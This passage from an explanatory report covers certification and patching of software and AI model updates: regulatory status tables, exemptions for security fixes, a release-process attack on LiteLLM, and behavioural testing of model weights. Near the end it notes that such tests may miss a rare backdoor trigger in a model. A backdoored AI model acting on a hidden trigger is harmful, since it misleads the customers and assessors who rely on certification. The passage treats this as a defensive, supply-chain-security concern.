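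It is not publicly known whether an update to a model already on sale counts as a new release under the framework. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. If every update counted, 30 days would be far too long for an urgent security fix, but if none did, a company could release a modest model and improve it substantially afterwards. The government would need a rule based on how much the model's abilities had changed, with an exception for urgent fixes.

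Government access to a model also doesn't give customers a certificate. Even if officials test the model for dangerous abilities and find none, a bank can't tell from that result whether next week's weight file is genuine.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NIST's patch guide | Guideline for federal agencies; voluntary for others |
| NIST's new controls of August 2025 | Optional unless an organisation or its regulator selects them |
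| NIST's older control on fixing flaws | Binding where a contract or approval scheme requires it |
| International guide to AI supply chains | Voluntary |
| Coalition for Secure AI's controls | Voluntary |
| SL5 | Voluntary first draft |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding; reporting duties apply, most others begin in December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
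| FDA change plans | Optional to submit; binding on changes made under them |
| OpenAI's release reviews | Company policy |
| US access before release | Officially voluntary |

### Whether certification delays urgent fixes

Critics of certification worry that it keeps people on old, vulnerable versions, and it probably sometimes does. Souppaya and Scarfone give two examples. Manufacturers of some safety-critical equipment make customers wait for a patch until it has been extensively tested and certified, and customers who install it themselves may lose their warranty and support. An organisation that must use FIPS-validated cryptography may also have to choose between keeping validated software with a known flaw and installing a patched version whose cryptographic module hasn't been validated yet.

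If the exposed server in the earlier example had to wait a month for a certified patch, nearly all the eventual break-ins would happen first. Waiting can also make the next emergency worse, because staff may have to install all the missed patches before the urgent one will work.

Regulators have therefore made exceptions for security fixes. According to the preamble of the Cyber Resilience Act, an update that only reduces security risk and does not change the product's purpose is not a substantial modification. The FDA usually requires no new submission for a change made solely to strengthen a device's security, and US law requires makers of connected medical devices to patch critical flaws as soon as possible. Certification therefore appears compatible with fast patching, at least for ordinary code.

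Someone can exploit these exceptions by labeling a larger change as a security fix, just as they can with a cooldown that lets security updates through immediately. An exempt update should at least carry a valid signature and a build record, and the supplier should have to test it fully soon after release.

Another proposal is to certify the supplier's process once and let the supplier release updates without further approval. This is much faster, but it has a serious problem: the process can change while the certificate is still valid. Before LiteLLM's October attack, an assessor who visited in September would have found isolated builds, signed images and a rule that someone must approve each release from a device in the office. The team relaxed that rule in the same week as the malicious release, when a certificate from September would still have been valid.

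More frequent visits would help only a little, since a few days were enough. It would be better for each release to carry evidence that the certified steps took place, and for the user's installer to reject any release without it. The office approval, for example, could produce a signature from a key that the project's administrators cannot replace. The certificate would then depend on the steps taken for each release rather than on an assessor's earlier visit.

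Assessors can also save time by retesting only what changed. This is often reasonable for code, because engineers can trace which parts of a program use the altered lines, though CrowdStrike's faulty configuration file showed that it still requires care. A model's weights can't be separated this way, because the same weights affect answers on many subjects. A tester therefore can't assume that a patch for medical questions leaves answers to legal ones unchanged.

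Nessler and colleagues make the clearest case for testing the product itself. They criticised the 2023 draft of the AI Act for requiring extensive documentation but no measurable level of quality. They compare an AI system to a knife trained to cut some vegetables, which may fail on others. The useful figure is how often the knife fails in the kitchens where people will use it, and a description of how it was made would not supply that. One of the paper's three authors works for TÜV Austria, a certification company that could profit from mandatory testing, but this doesn't weaken the statistical argument.

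Testing every version this way takes a lot of work. If each monthly update needs 3,000 fresh cases, a supplier needs 36,000 a year, and experts may have to grade many of the answers. Nessler and colleagues accept that the effort is often unavoidable, though testers can sometimes reduce it by drawing more cases from the riskiest situations and correcting for this in the results.

The FDA's scheme suggests a workable compromise. An assessor could approve the tests and pass marks in advance, keep a supply of unseen test cases, and run the tests automatically on each new version. The supplier would get a result in hours or days instead of months, and the certificate would cover the version that customers receive. For an urgent fix, the assessor could run a short set of tests first and the full set during a staged rollout. These tests would not reliably find a rare trigger, so the certificate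 should state what they covered and not declare the model free of backdoors.

### Where the rules for code carry over

Model updates should be delivered with the same safeguards as code. A program can hash, sign and log a weight file exactly as it would a Python package, and nothing about AI justifies skipping these steps. But the comparison with code is misleading when a rule relies on someone being able to read the change or trace its effects.

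| Rule for code | Does it work for weights? |
|---|---|
| Verify the publisher and the file | Yes |
| Record how the supplier made it | Yes, though the record must also cover data and training settings |
| Install on a few machines first | Yes, if someone also watches the quality of the answers |
| Keep the old version for rollback | Yes, with its matching adapter, template and compression |
| Have a second person review the change | Only for the data, code and settings behind it |
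| Rebuild it and compare | Rarely for training; sometimes for compression |
| Retest only the parts that changed | No: retest all important behaviour |
| Separate security fixes from other changes | Sometimes for filters and prefixes; rarely for retrained weights |
| Certify one version | Yes, but for a stated use and set-up, and only as far as the tests reach |

Model updates need more behavioural testing than most code does, because easier checks, such as reading the source, are not available for weights. An organisation that applied only its software rules to weights would verify the signature, run a few tests and approve the file without being able to review its contents.

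Most of these rules also assume that the user decides when to install an update. With a hosted model, the supplier decides, but customers can partly address this in the contract. Souppaya and Scarfone suggest asking software suppliers how they test patches, how often those patches cause serious problems, and whether customers can go back to the previous version. A customer of a hosted model should also ask for notice of every change to the weights, prompts and filters, and for access to both versions for long enough to compare them.
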